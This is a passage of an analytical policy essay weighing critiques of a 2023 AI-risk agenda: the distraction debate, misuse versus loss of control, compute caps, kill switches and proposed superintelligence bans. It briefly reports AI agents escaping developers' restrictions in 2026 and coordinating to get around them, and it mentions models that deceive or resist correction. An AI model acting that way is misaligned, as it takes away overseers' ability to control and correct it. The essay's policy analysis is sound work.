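The criticism became sharper after the extinction statement of 30 May, because heads of AI companies had signed it. In Amnesty International's *Global: Companies must act now*, published that June, Eliza Campbell and Michael Kleinman called it a "brutal double irony" that the people warning about the end of civilisation were building the technology, and that their companies had the power to make it benefit people, or at least do no harm. They did not argue that extinction was impossible. They wanted companies to follow the human rights due diligence procedure in United Nations principles for business, which involves looking for actual and potential harms, disclosing and reducing them, and making amends where appropriate. They also wanted developers to consult marginalised communities while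 designing products, since those communities are the most likely to suffer. Early versions of ChatGPT, for example, had suggested that Indigenous women were "worth" less than other people.

Others were harsher. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker listed present harms including exploited labour, stolen data and the resources that AI consumes. An opinion piece in Undark suggested that companies call attention to a hypothetical threat because doing so demands much less sacrifice than dealing with immediate harms. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI at Sheffield, said there was no evidence of an existential threat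 and pointed instead to inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing, justice, job interviews and airports.

Few of the critics explained how the distraction would work, but Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* did. It argues that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a dramatic danger can draw a whole society's attention away from duller ones.

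On 30 October, six days after the October paper's release, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Rishi Sunak an open letter about the coming summit. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech*, lists Amnesty, Liberty, Mozilla and the main British, American and international trade union confederations among the signatories. They described a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Their examples of present harm were workers fired by an algorithm, borrowers profiled by identity or postcode, and people subject to biometric surveillance or discredited methods of predictive policing. They also complained that small businesses and artists were being squeezed out as a few technology companies gained power.

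The signatories wrote that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) had similarly asked in May why anyone should trust us to handle future dangers if we won't do the hard work on those already here. This is a sensible point, since institutions learn by enforcing rules, but it assumes that there is time to learn, and Bengio and colleagues thought there might not be. Calling future risks "speculative" was also easier to defend in 2023 than it was after AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked real organisations in 2026.

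None of these critics was reviewing the October paper. Myers West was discussing the March letter, while Campbell and Kleinman, Baker and Sharkey were responding to the May statement. The open letter criticised the summit, as did Amnesty International's *Global UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) and ARTICLE 19's *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home*, which objected to the guest list. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) came closer, naming Hinton and Bengio among the "AI safety people" who had come to dominate public debate, but it criticised the men rather than their proposals.

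The accusation of hypocrisy is hard to apply to the paper, which no chief executive of a leading AI company signed. The criticism of the summit's scope applies only in part, because Bengio and colleagues wrote that misinformation and discrimination from algorithms were "already evident today". The demand for wider participation is harder for them to answer, because they wanted regulators with technical expertise and the power to act quickly but gave no role to unions, human-rights groups or people affected by automated decisions.

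Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) made the fullest academic version of the complaint in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms they found into 14 categories. They argued that the summit and a parallel G7 process had left a "visibility gap" around well-documented harms. Their review is good evidence that researchers had documented a wide range of harms, but not that extinction warnings caused governments to neglect those harms, because it did not measure what governments would otherwise have discussed.

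### The authors' reply

Bengio and colleagues answered this objection in advance, writing, "This is not a question of either/or." They argued that present and future risks often share mechanisms and solutions, and that investment in governance and safety would help with both. For the first claim they cited *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), an August article that one of them had co-written. It defended the May extinction statement, which Brauner and Chan had helped to write and collect signatures for. They reported that the most common objection they had heard was that extinction warnings distract from present harms.

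Brauner and Chan argue that present and future harms share two root causes. One is that nobody has solved alignment. They describe an American healthcare algorithm that was supposed to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but used the cost of past care as a stand-in for need. Because of institutional racism, less money had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The designers had given it a measurable target that differed from what they wanted, and it discriminated without anyone intending it to. An advanced AI system might acquire a dangerous goal in the same way.

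The other root cause is competitive pressure combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority used AI-created risk profiles to accuse families of fraud, and wrongly demanded large repayments that pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty. Brauner and Chan say the authority had replaced human judgement with AI for efficiency. They expect the same pressures to drive the handover of decisions to AI that the October paper describes.

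The health example is the better of the two. It shows the same basic error at a small scale, although the remedy may be quite different. Once someone compares the algorithm's scores with how ill the patients are, the designers can choose a better target, and the algorithm will not resist the change. The Dutch tax authority had no competitors, so its case is evidence about weak accountability more than about competitive pressure.

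Brauner and Chan concede that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction, but they propose four remedies for both: democratic control over the supply of computing power and data, independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on social impacts. The October paper has close equivalents of the audits and the funding, but it reduces democratic control to governments monitoring supercomputers and does not require human oversight of critical decisions. Those two proposals would have done the most for people like the Dutch families. Brauner and Chan's article, which Bengio and colleagues cite for shared solutions, is therefore a better answer to the critics than the October paper's own list of measures.

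### A licence that covers bias and loss of control

On 25 October, a day after the paper's release, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute sent leading members of the US Congress their own joint agenda, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023). Encode Justice was a youth movement with nearly 900 members, and the Future of Life Institute had published the pause letter that Myers West criticised. The two organisations rejected the "false choice" between documented harms and possible catastrophes and said that AI governance was "not zero-sum".

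The two organisations asked for a tiered federal licensing system, similar to one that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed. It would cover general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrow AI, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would look for bias, discrimination and behavioural manipulation as well as loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. A developer of an advanced system would have to demonstrate that it was ethical, fair, safe and reliable, and that its benefits outweighed its risks. A new agency, modelled on the one that regulates road safety, would run the licensing system. They also wanted civil society, academics and the public to have a central part in making policy, and said industry should not dominate.

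This programme is more balanced than the October paper's. A licence for high-risk uses could cover hiring or policing software that is not frontier AI, and a developer could fail the test because its product was unfair. But customers will put a general-purpose model to thousands of uses, so its developer cannot easily show that it is fair in all of them, and a regulator who took the requirement literally might never issue a licence. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute also name job losses among the present harms, but a licence would do little for workers replaced by safe and unbiased AI.

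The argument over "either/or" raises two questions that need different evidence: whether attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms, and whether a joint agenda gives each kind of risk a fair share of the remedies.

### Experiments on distraction

The best evidence on attention comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines and opening passages about catastrophic risks from AI, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT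 had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ only in subject.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about catastrophe differed from the control group's. The last column gives the p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect), corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

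| Rating | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
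| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about catastrophe made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, the other seven differences in the table should be negative, but only one is. That difference is the largest in the table and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it shouldn't be ignored. However, it did not recur in the third study, which the researchers designed partly to check the first two. Participants in that study also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms more likely, whichever headlines they had read.

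The article's title is a little stronger than its results. Hoes and Gilardi report in the text that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction, and Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further, taking the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

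The experiments are limited because people read a handful of headlines once, whereas the critics were complaining about months of coverage, and because no group read about both kinds of risk together. Hoes and Gilardi cite *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* as an example of the existential-risk narrative, but their headlines on catastrophe are much closer to the one-sentence statement of May 2023 than to a paper that also discusses injustice and surveillance.

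No other team appears to have repeated the experiments. The closest later work is by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages about AI on the public. They conclude that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rises when messages are about more immediate harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. This fits the finding that people worry most about immediate harms. It also suggests that campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms too. Several of the researchers work for advocacy or campaigning organisations. They studied which messages move people, not whether one worry displaces another.

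### Opinion, legislative time and money

Public concern about discrimination could remain high while officials spent their time on something else. A survey participant can rate every danger ten out of ten, but legislatures have limited sitting days, regulators have limited staff, and research funders have limited money. The clearest example is the two-day Bletchley Park summit, where the UK government had chosen to concentrate on misuse and loss of control. Only one of the four roundtables on risks dealt with threats to democracy, human rights, fairness and equality.

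In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider whether talk about existential risk distracts politicians and businesses from present harms. They examine four effects that critics allege: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by technology executives who favour self-regulation, companies that steer discussion towards the future, and politicians who legislate for future AI. They find little evidence for any of them. The success of ChatGPT, for example, is a simpler explanation for the investment, and tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their products by playing down the risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

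These examples refute the strongest version of the critics' claim, that politicians had stopped acting on present harms, but they do not show how much more politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. California's legislators had still spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, accept that there may be some trade-offs. Their example is cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data, which may be a priority for someone worried about current AI but useless to someone worried about extinction. They defend the summit's narrow focus by arguing that international meetings naturally concentrate on global problems, just as climate summits put warming ahead of air pollution. This is reasonable, but it implies that the organisers had to put some topics ahead of others.

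The critics have a stronger case when they point to spending. According to *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 article in *Science* excerpted by the Social Science Research Council, large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harm from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most general AI models. But the new spending and the cuts may have had separate causes. The companies might have cut those teams anyway to save money, and the British government might not have spent the £100 million on discrimination even if it had been less worried about advanced AI. Fear of catastrophe may even have increased the total budget for AI policy. To find out whether the warnings diverted resources from present harms, researchers would need to track budgets, staff and legislative time over several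 years, and compare governments that took up the extinction warnings with those that did not.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, concludes that the Zurich experiments are evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract individuals from present harms. It also concludes that the experiments don't settle whether the warnings divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention from those harms.

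### A fair share of remedies

A joint agenda can neglect one of its subjects even if nobody is distracted. The October paper offers little against inequality and surveillance, and evidence that the public still cares about both would not fix that. But there is no agreed measure of a fair share, and much of the quarrel about distraction is a disagreement about how likely the larger dangers are. Somebody who thinks extinction fairly likely this century will want most of the money spent on preventing it, while Sharkey, who sees no evidence of the danger, would presumably want none spent on it.

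An easier test is whether an agenda offers anything to a particular victim. Suppose that an American tax office repeated the Dutch authority's mistake. The October paper's strictest measures would not apply, because a risk-profiling program is not a frontier system. Nor would its liability rule, which covers only the developers and owners of frontier systems. The paper's rules on incident reporting and whistleblower protection might bring the errors to light, if they extended to a public office and its software. Under the licensing system that Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute proposed, the program would probably count as a high-risk use, and an independent evaluator would have to check it for bias before the office could use it. Neither agenda sets out how the families would get their money back. Amnesty's due diligence includes making amends to people who have been harmed,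 but Campbell and Kleinman asked this of companies that develop generative AI, not of tax offices.

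## The objection that loss of control needs its own, stricter remedy

Some of the people who most feared extinction had the opposite complaint to Amnesty's. They thought a joint agenda did too little about loss of control, because it treated uncontrollable AI as one danger among several and relied on tests, company promises and a power to intervene later.

### An unsafe model in good hands

Suppose a company keeps its newest model in a guarded data centre, vets every employee and sells access to nobody. These measures leave terrorists very little chance of using the model, but they do not make it safe if it has acquired a goal that its developers did not intend.

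Bengio and colleagues knew that making AI safe and preventing its misuse were separate problems. If somebody built advanced autonomous systems today, they wrote, "we would not know how to make them safe", and even if we did, governments would lack the institutions to prevent misuse. The case for a separate remedy starts from a point they did not spell out, that a government could prevent misuse and still be left with an unsafe model.

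In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with AI that surpasses human abilities, treat loss of control, misuse, war and permanent authoritarian rule as separate risks. They rate four possible futures against each. They rate the risk of misuse as low but the risk of loss of control as high if the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. They rate both risks as high if governments continue to regulate lightly. They rate both as low only if countries together build the means to halt AI development and eventually use them.

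The ratings are judgements by two people who think loss of control is the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. A reader who thinks it much less likely can still accept the comparison, because secrecy and tight access clearly do more to prevent theft than to shape a model's goals.

Fear of misuse can also make loss of control more likely. Someone who expects AI to obey its owner, and fears that a hostile government will own it, has a good reason to build it first. But building it first gives no protection if nobody can control it, and rushing leaves less time for safety work. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). His conclusion also depends on the winner staying in control, although he was talking more about America's lead over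 China than about misuse.

Krueger, who co-wrote the October paper, dislikes the division. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is "structural", like climate change. He expected irresponsible and negligent deployment, and pointed out that even the doom stories of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning of extinction, involve races and teams that talk themselves into cutting corners. On this view, asking whether a catastrophe was malicious or accidental distracts from the competition that made it likely. This is an argument for a joint agenda, or at least for putting measures against racing at the centre of one.

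A single catastrophe can also depend on both a reckless person and a misaligned system. AI Impacts' *Misalignment and misuse* describes a hypothetical businessman, Bob, who knowingly accepts an arrangement in which his business thrives and AI systems control the future. This looks like misuse because Bob chose the outcome, but the values that prevailed were the AI systems'. The example shows that misuse and misalignment overlap. It is weaker evidence that they need the same remedy, because a law against such arrangements would restrain Bob without changing the AI, and better alignment wouldn't restrain him.

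Misuse also covers more than one problem. Richard Ngo argued in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that military programmes have probably produced most of the worst biological weapons. Worrying about terrorists is a reason to restrict open models, but people who worry about states may want more of them, because a military will have AI anyway and openness could help those defending against it.

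*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* is furthest from the critics who want a stricter remedy. It argues that if we can stop an AI from doing harm when a cunning adversary orders it to, we will "almost certainly" have solved unintended harm as well. That would be plausible if the solution were a model that reliably refused to harm anyone. But the essay relies on society's long experience of controlling blades, firearms and nuclear weapons, none of which has goals. Laws and background checks can restrain a gun's owner, but they would do much less to restrain a weapon that chose its own targets.

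### A consortium and a cap on computing power

Miotti and Wasil published *Taking control* (2023) a week after the October paper. Andrea Miotti worked at Control AI, a campaign group, and Conjecture, an AI company. They wrote for the Bletchley Park summit and concentrated on extinction. They list the October paper among their references but ask governments for much stricter measures.

Their central proposal is a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. MAGIC would be the world's only AGI project, with researchers from every member country working in closed facilities on an isolated network. It would also enforce two limits on the computing power used to train a model. Above the higher limit, which Miotti and Wasil would initially set at 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, only MAGIC could develop AI.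 Between the two limits, a company would have to convince a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Below the lower limit, for which they give no figure, developers could carry on as before.

| Issue | Bengio and colleagues | Miotti and Wasil |
|---|---|---|
| Who may build the most capable systems | Companies, under licence if a government requires it | MAGIC alone |
| What triggers the strictest controls | "Worrying capabilities" | The amount of computing power used in training |
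| Who must prove what | Regulators look for dangerous capabilities | Developers show that the risk is acceptably low |
| How long a stop lasts | Until adequate protections are ready | Until researchers and world leaders have compelling evidence of safety |
| Companies' voluntary promises | Useful until regulation is in place | Inadequate against extinction |
| Emergencies | Incident reports and a power to pause | A "kill switch" that governments test in regular drills |
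| Other countries | National bodies that can help to reach agreements | A treaty within a year of the summit, with sanctions and export controls to encourage membership |

Under the October paper, development continues until somebody finds a reason to stop it, whereas *Taking control* would stop the largest projects at once and require a reason to restart them. Miotti and Wasil described its limit of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations as around the size of ChatGPT, so companies could not have trained anything much larger than a product already in public use. The limit was also a hundredth of the 10<sup>26</sup> that Anderljung and colleagues had mentioned as a possible threshold for regulation.

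A cap has the advantage that officials can apply it before anyone knows what a model can do. Miotti and Wasil argue that relying on dangerous-capability evaluations would require complete lists of dangerous scenarios and capabilities and a reliable test for each, and that none of these exists. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that frontier systems develop unforeseen capabilities that developers sometimes discover "well after deployment", but took this as a reason to improve the tests.

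Miotti and Wasil concede that the cap, like any fixed threshold, would protect less as algorithms improved. To maintain the same degree of protection, MAGIC would have to keep lowering the limit, which would gradually restrict smaller developers too.

Their demand for evidence of safety is even stricter than it first appears. A developer might have to show that it understands how its model reaches conclusions, that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and that breaking its safeguards would cost more than, say, $100,000. Miotti and Wasil admit that experts do not know how to demonstrate such safety. Until researchers found a way, the rule would in effect have banned everything above the lower limit. Someone who expects AI to cause extinction may find that acceptable, but it would be hard to justify as a remedy for fraud or ordinary hacking.

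The two agendas also disagree about if-then commitments, which Miotti and Wasil discuss under the industry's name, "responsible scaling policies". They object that a company decides for itself how much risk to accept, need not say in advance what it will do when it finds a dangerous capability, and may break its promise if it thinks a competitor is more dangerous. The October paper calls for detailed, independently scrutinised commitments, which would answer part of this but not their best objection, that the necessary safeguards may not exist. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that it did not yet know what safeguards its most advanced category of systems would need.

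In practice, misuse and loss of control differ most in the safeguards available. A company that finds its model is good at hacking can check its customers' identities or block certain requests. If it finds that its model resists correction, it may have no safeguard to add, in which case the only useful promise is to stop.

Bengio and colleagues moved partway in this direction in their November 2023 revision, which appeared within two weeks of *Taking control*. They also put the burden of proof on developers, but they kept the controls conditional and did not propose a single world project. MAGIC would concentrate power more than any licensing system would. Miotti and Wasil promise democratic oversight but give few details of how the member countries would share control.

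### Being prepared to stop

The October paper recommends that governments "be prepared to" license or pause exceptionally capable systems. The best argument for this cautious wording is that people who disagree about when such systems will arrive can all support it. A minister who doubts they will arrive soon might accept a power to stop them but would reject a cap that takes effect next month. The same argument favours the automatic triggers in the *Science* version.

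Some advocates of a halt now make a similar argument. Barnett and Scher distinguish an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop dangerous AI development, from a decision to use it. They want a halt eventually, but they think it "should be uncontroversial" that humanity should be able to stop if it chooses. They add that the ability to monitor and restrict AI would also help against terrorism, so even people who doubt that alignment is difficult have reasons to build the switch.

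Several measures in *Taking control*, a paper about extinction, would also serve both purposes. Miotti and Wasil illustrate a kill switch drill with an imagined case of misuse, in which a new way of writing prompts lets ChatGPT's users carry out highly dangerous cyberattacks. Officials would contact OpenAI and arrange to withdraw the service for a few minutes.

The drills would have been a good addition to the October paper, which asks governments to be prepared but doesn't explain what preparation involves. A government can easily claim to be ready if it never has to show how long it would take to halt a training run.

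A more serious weakness of the conditional approach is that it works only if the warning comes early enough. Miotti and Wasil think governments cannot wait until the risks of such a fast-moving technology are imminent. The incidents of 2026 support both sides. AI agents escaped their developers' restrictions without causing a catastrophe, which suggests that there may be warnings. But *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents reached the internet by themselves and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the incident, and a power to pause is not much use while nobody knows about the problem.

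### What each belief supports

The October paper's agenda rests on the beliefs that AI is progressing rapidly and that nobody knows how to align it reliably. A reader can hold one belief without the other, and each supports a different part of the agenda.

| | Alignment is unsolved | Alignment is solved or easy |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is rapid | The whole programme, including readiness to license or halt autonomous systems | Monitoring, dangerous-capability evaluations, access controls, information security and liability for misuse |
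| Progress is slow | Alignment research, with enough monitoring to notice if the pace changes | Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and liability for ordinary harms |

Rapid progress is enough to justify monitoring, evaluations and safeguards against misuse. If models may soon be able to help an amateur make a pathogen, a government needs to know which models can do so and who has access to them, whether or not those models have goals of their own.

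A government that expected rapid progress but not loss of control might still want licences, but with different conditions. It would ask the developer to guard the weights and screen its customers. Once the developer had done both, the government would have little reason to stop it building autonomous systems. It might even want more of them, since an obedient agent could defend a hospital's network around the clock. Much of the alignment research would become unnecessary, though work on robustness would still help keep criminals from getting round a model's safeguards. Concentrated power would be a greater worry, because a dictator could rely on AI to obey.

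If alignment is unsolved but progress is slow, engineers could study the failures of weak systems and correct them, much as they have with other machines. Research would still be worthwhile, but researchers would already have the time that a pause is meant to provide. Monitoring would still be sensible as insurance, since experts have misjudged the pace of progress before.

If both beliefs are false, most of what remains is ordinary product regulation. Present harms don't depend on either belief, so a victim of the Dutch tax authority's mistake would still need help.

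Someone who holds both beliefs still needs further premises to support a halt. Other countries would have to stop too, researchers would have to use the time well, and the halt would have to be enforceable without giving the enforcers dangerous powers. Barnett and Scher think that learning to proceed safely might take decades. If so, the six-month pause requested in the March 2023 open letter would have achieved little by itself.

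The evidence for rapid progress is now much stronger than the evidence about alignment. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The agents that escaped show that current methods of alignment and control sometimes fail, but they don't show how hard it would be to find better ones. The evidence therefore supports the October paper's monitoring and testing more firmly than it supports a long halt.

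The two beliefs also interact. Faster progress leaves less time to solve alignment, but AI that can automate research might also speed up safety work. Nobody knows which effect will be larger.

### From a statement to a bill

Two years after the October paper, at least four of its authors (Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Harari) signed a stricter proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on 22 October 2025. The statement has since received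 71,390 signatures.

The demand for controllability rests mainly on the risk of losing control. But the statement's introduction also mentions lost civil liberties and threats to national security, and a superintelligence that obeyed a dictator would hardly count as safe. Bengio gave misuse equal weight. According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), he wanted systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment or malicious use". The separate condition of public support concerns the right of people outside the AI companies to take part in the decision.

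Russell said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. He had a point, since the prohibition would end if its conditions were met. But it is still a substantial change, at least for these four authors, because the October paper allowed development to continue unless a government intervened, while the 2025 statement would forbid it until scientists and the public agreed.

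The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, goes further still. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment, as Roll Call reported. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

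Sanders and Casar's bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The definition applies whether the system would act on its own initiative or for human plotters.

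The bill therefore covers both misuse and loss of control. In their first announcement, its sponsors gave AI escaping human control as the main reason for the bill and biological weapons as a second. By the time they unveiled it, Casar was warning of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The bill also prohibits systems with any of six "precursor" traits. Among these, the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons is mainly a misuse concern, while the ability to deceive humans or modify its own functions relates more to loss of control.

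Supporting a permanent ban requires a stronger belief than supporting a temporary pause. If alignment is merely unsolved, a government should be willing to lift the ban once somebody solves it. A permanent ban makes sense only if alignment will never be reliable enough, or if superintelligence would be too dangerous even when it obeyed. The pause, on the other hand, could end too early. It would end when officials had written rules and set up a review process, which they could do before anyone had solved alignment. Protection against loss of control would then depend largely on how strict the rules were.

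The list of precursor traits is also very broad. Reason points out that any one of them would make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own account the bill would outlaw existing frontier models. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Reason is a libertarian magazine and unlikely to welcome a new federal department, but its reading of the bill is convincing. Under a cap on computing power, a developer would at least know in advance whether a project was legal.

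More people worry about superintelligence than support the bill to ban it. Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. But the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) also reported that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". His reaction is some evidence that conditional measures can attract people who will not support a ban.

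Legislators have since proposed narrower versions. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna planned a temporary ban on recursive AI as part of a wider bill. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thought it might win some Republican support. Such a ban is meant to slow AI progress. It could delay new tools for criminals and give alignment researchers more time, so people could vote for it even if they disagree about which danger is greater. Its drafters would have to decide how much help from AI a human engineer may use before the law treats the AI as the designer. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it.

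## Do the same measures work against different risks?

Bengio and colleagues write that present and emerging risks often share solutions, and that investment in governance and safety will help with both. They cite the Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, a one-page list from June 2023, for the second point. This is a stronger claim than that the same measures attract people who fear different dangers, because a measure can do that without working against all of those dangers.

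### A one-page list

The first of the three entries on the list is legal liability for harm, so that a large developer cannot use a standard disclaimer to leave all responsibility with the smaller firms that build on its models. The second is regulatory scrutiny throughout a model's development, including scrutiny of its training data. The third is human oversight, meaning that a person can override an automated decision.

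The Center for AI Safety lists a present and a future benefit for each proposal. Liability would help people harmed by misinformation or biased algorithms get redress, and would give companies a reason to put safety first. Rules on training data could reduce bias and might keep a system from learning the wrong goal. A human overseer could correct an unfair decision or disable a hazardous system before it does harm.

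The Center for AI Safety describes each of these benefits in a sentence or two and gives no example of a law that achieved both. Its list is better evidence that two opposing camps could ask for the same things than that one law could achieve both benefits. The first two proposals come from a policy brief by the AI Now Institute, whose managing director had called the March 2023 pause letter a distraction. The Center openly sought this agreement, writing that consensus around such proposals would help to get them enacted.

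Human oversight can work better against some risks than others. A bank employee can check a refused loan against the applicant's records, but someone overseeing a system that produces convincing false answers may approve them, a problem that "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" describes. The paper also adopts only part of the list, with no rule on training data or human oversight.

### Expert ratings for four kinds of risk

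*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea more directly with a survey, which 76 of the 303 invited experts completed. About 38% of the respondents specialised in AI safety, 18% in discrimination and bias, 17% in democratic processes, 16% in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the rest in critical infrastructure.

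The experts considered 27 measures that developers of large general-purpose models could take. For each measure, they rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that it would effectively reduce four risks drawn from the EU's AI Act:

- disruption of critical sectors, for instance through cyberattacks
- damage to democratic processes
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- harmful bias and discrimination

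They also chose the ten measures that they thought would work best in combination.

These categories are useful for testing the October paper's claim because they include both discrimination, a present harm, and catastrophic misuse. But they leave out loss of control and concentration of power, so we cannot learn from the survey whether a measure that works against terrorists would also work against an AI system that humans can't control.

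Uuk and colleagues single out three measures. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91% of the experts agreed that sharing incident reports and security information would be effective, 70 to 86% agreed on risk assessments before deployment, and 62 to 87% agreed on independent audits before deployment. Almost two-thirds of the experts included audits among their ten choices. Protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess how a company tests its models each also had more than 60% agreement for every risk.

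This supports the October paper's proposals for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and access to models before deployment. Several of its other proposals did less well. The measure closest to spending a third of research budgets on safety was devoting a significant share of staff and computing power to it, which was not among the eight priority measures that Uuk and colleagues drew up from the results. Some experts pointed out that it is hard to separate safety work from capabilities work, and that companies could game the rule.

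Registration of large training runs did not make the list either. A couple of experts thought it more relevant to existential risks and laboratory accidents than to the four risks in the survey, so its rating may partly reflect the choice of risks. Experts had mixed opinions on advanced information security. Customer identity checks, a form of access control, drew the most doubts about feasibility, though only 9% of the experts considered them infeasible. Safety cases, which the *Science* version had made central six months before the survey results came out, also scored relatively low. Licensing and liability were not among the 27 measures that Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to rate, and appear only in the experts' own suggestions for further measures.

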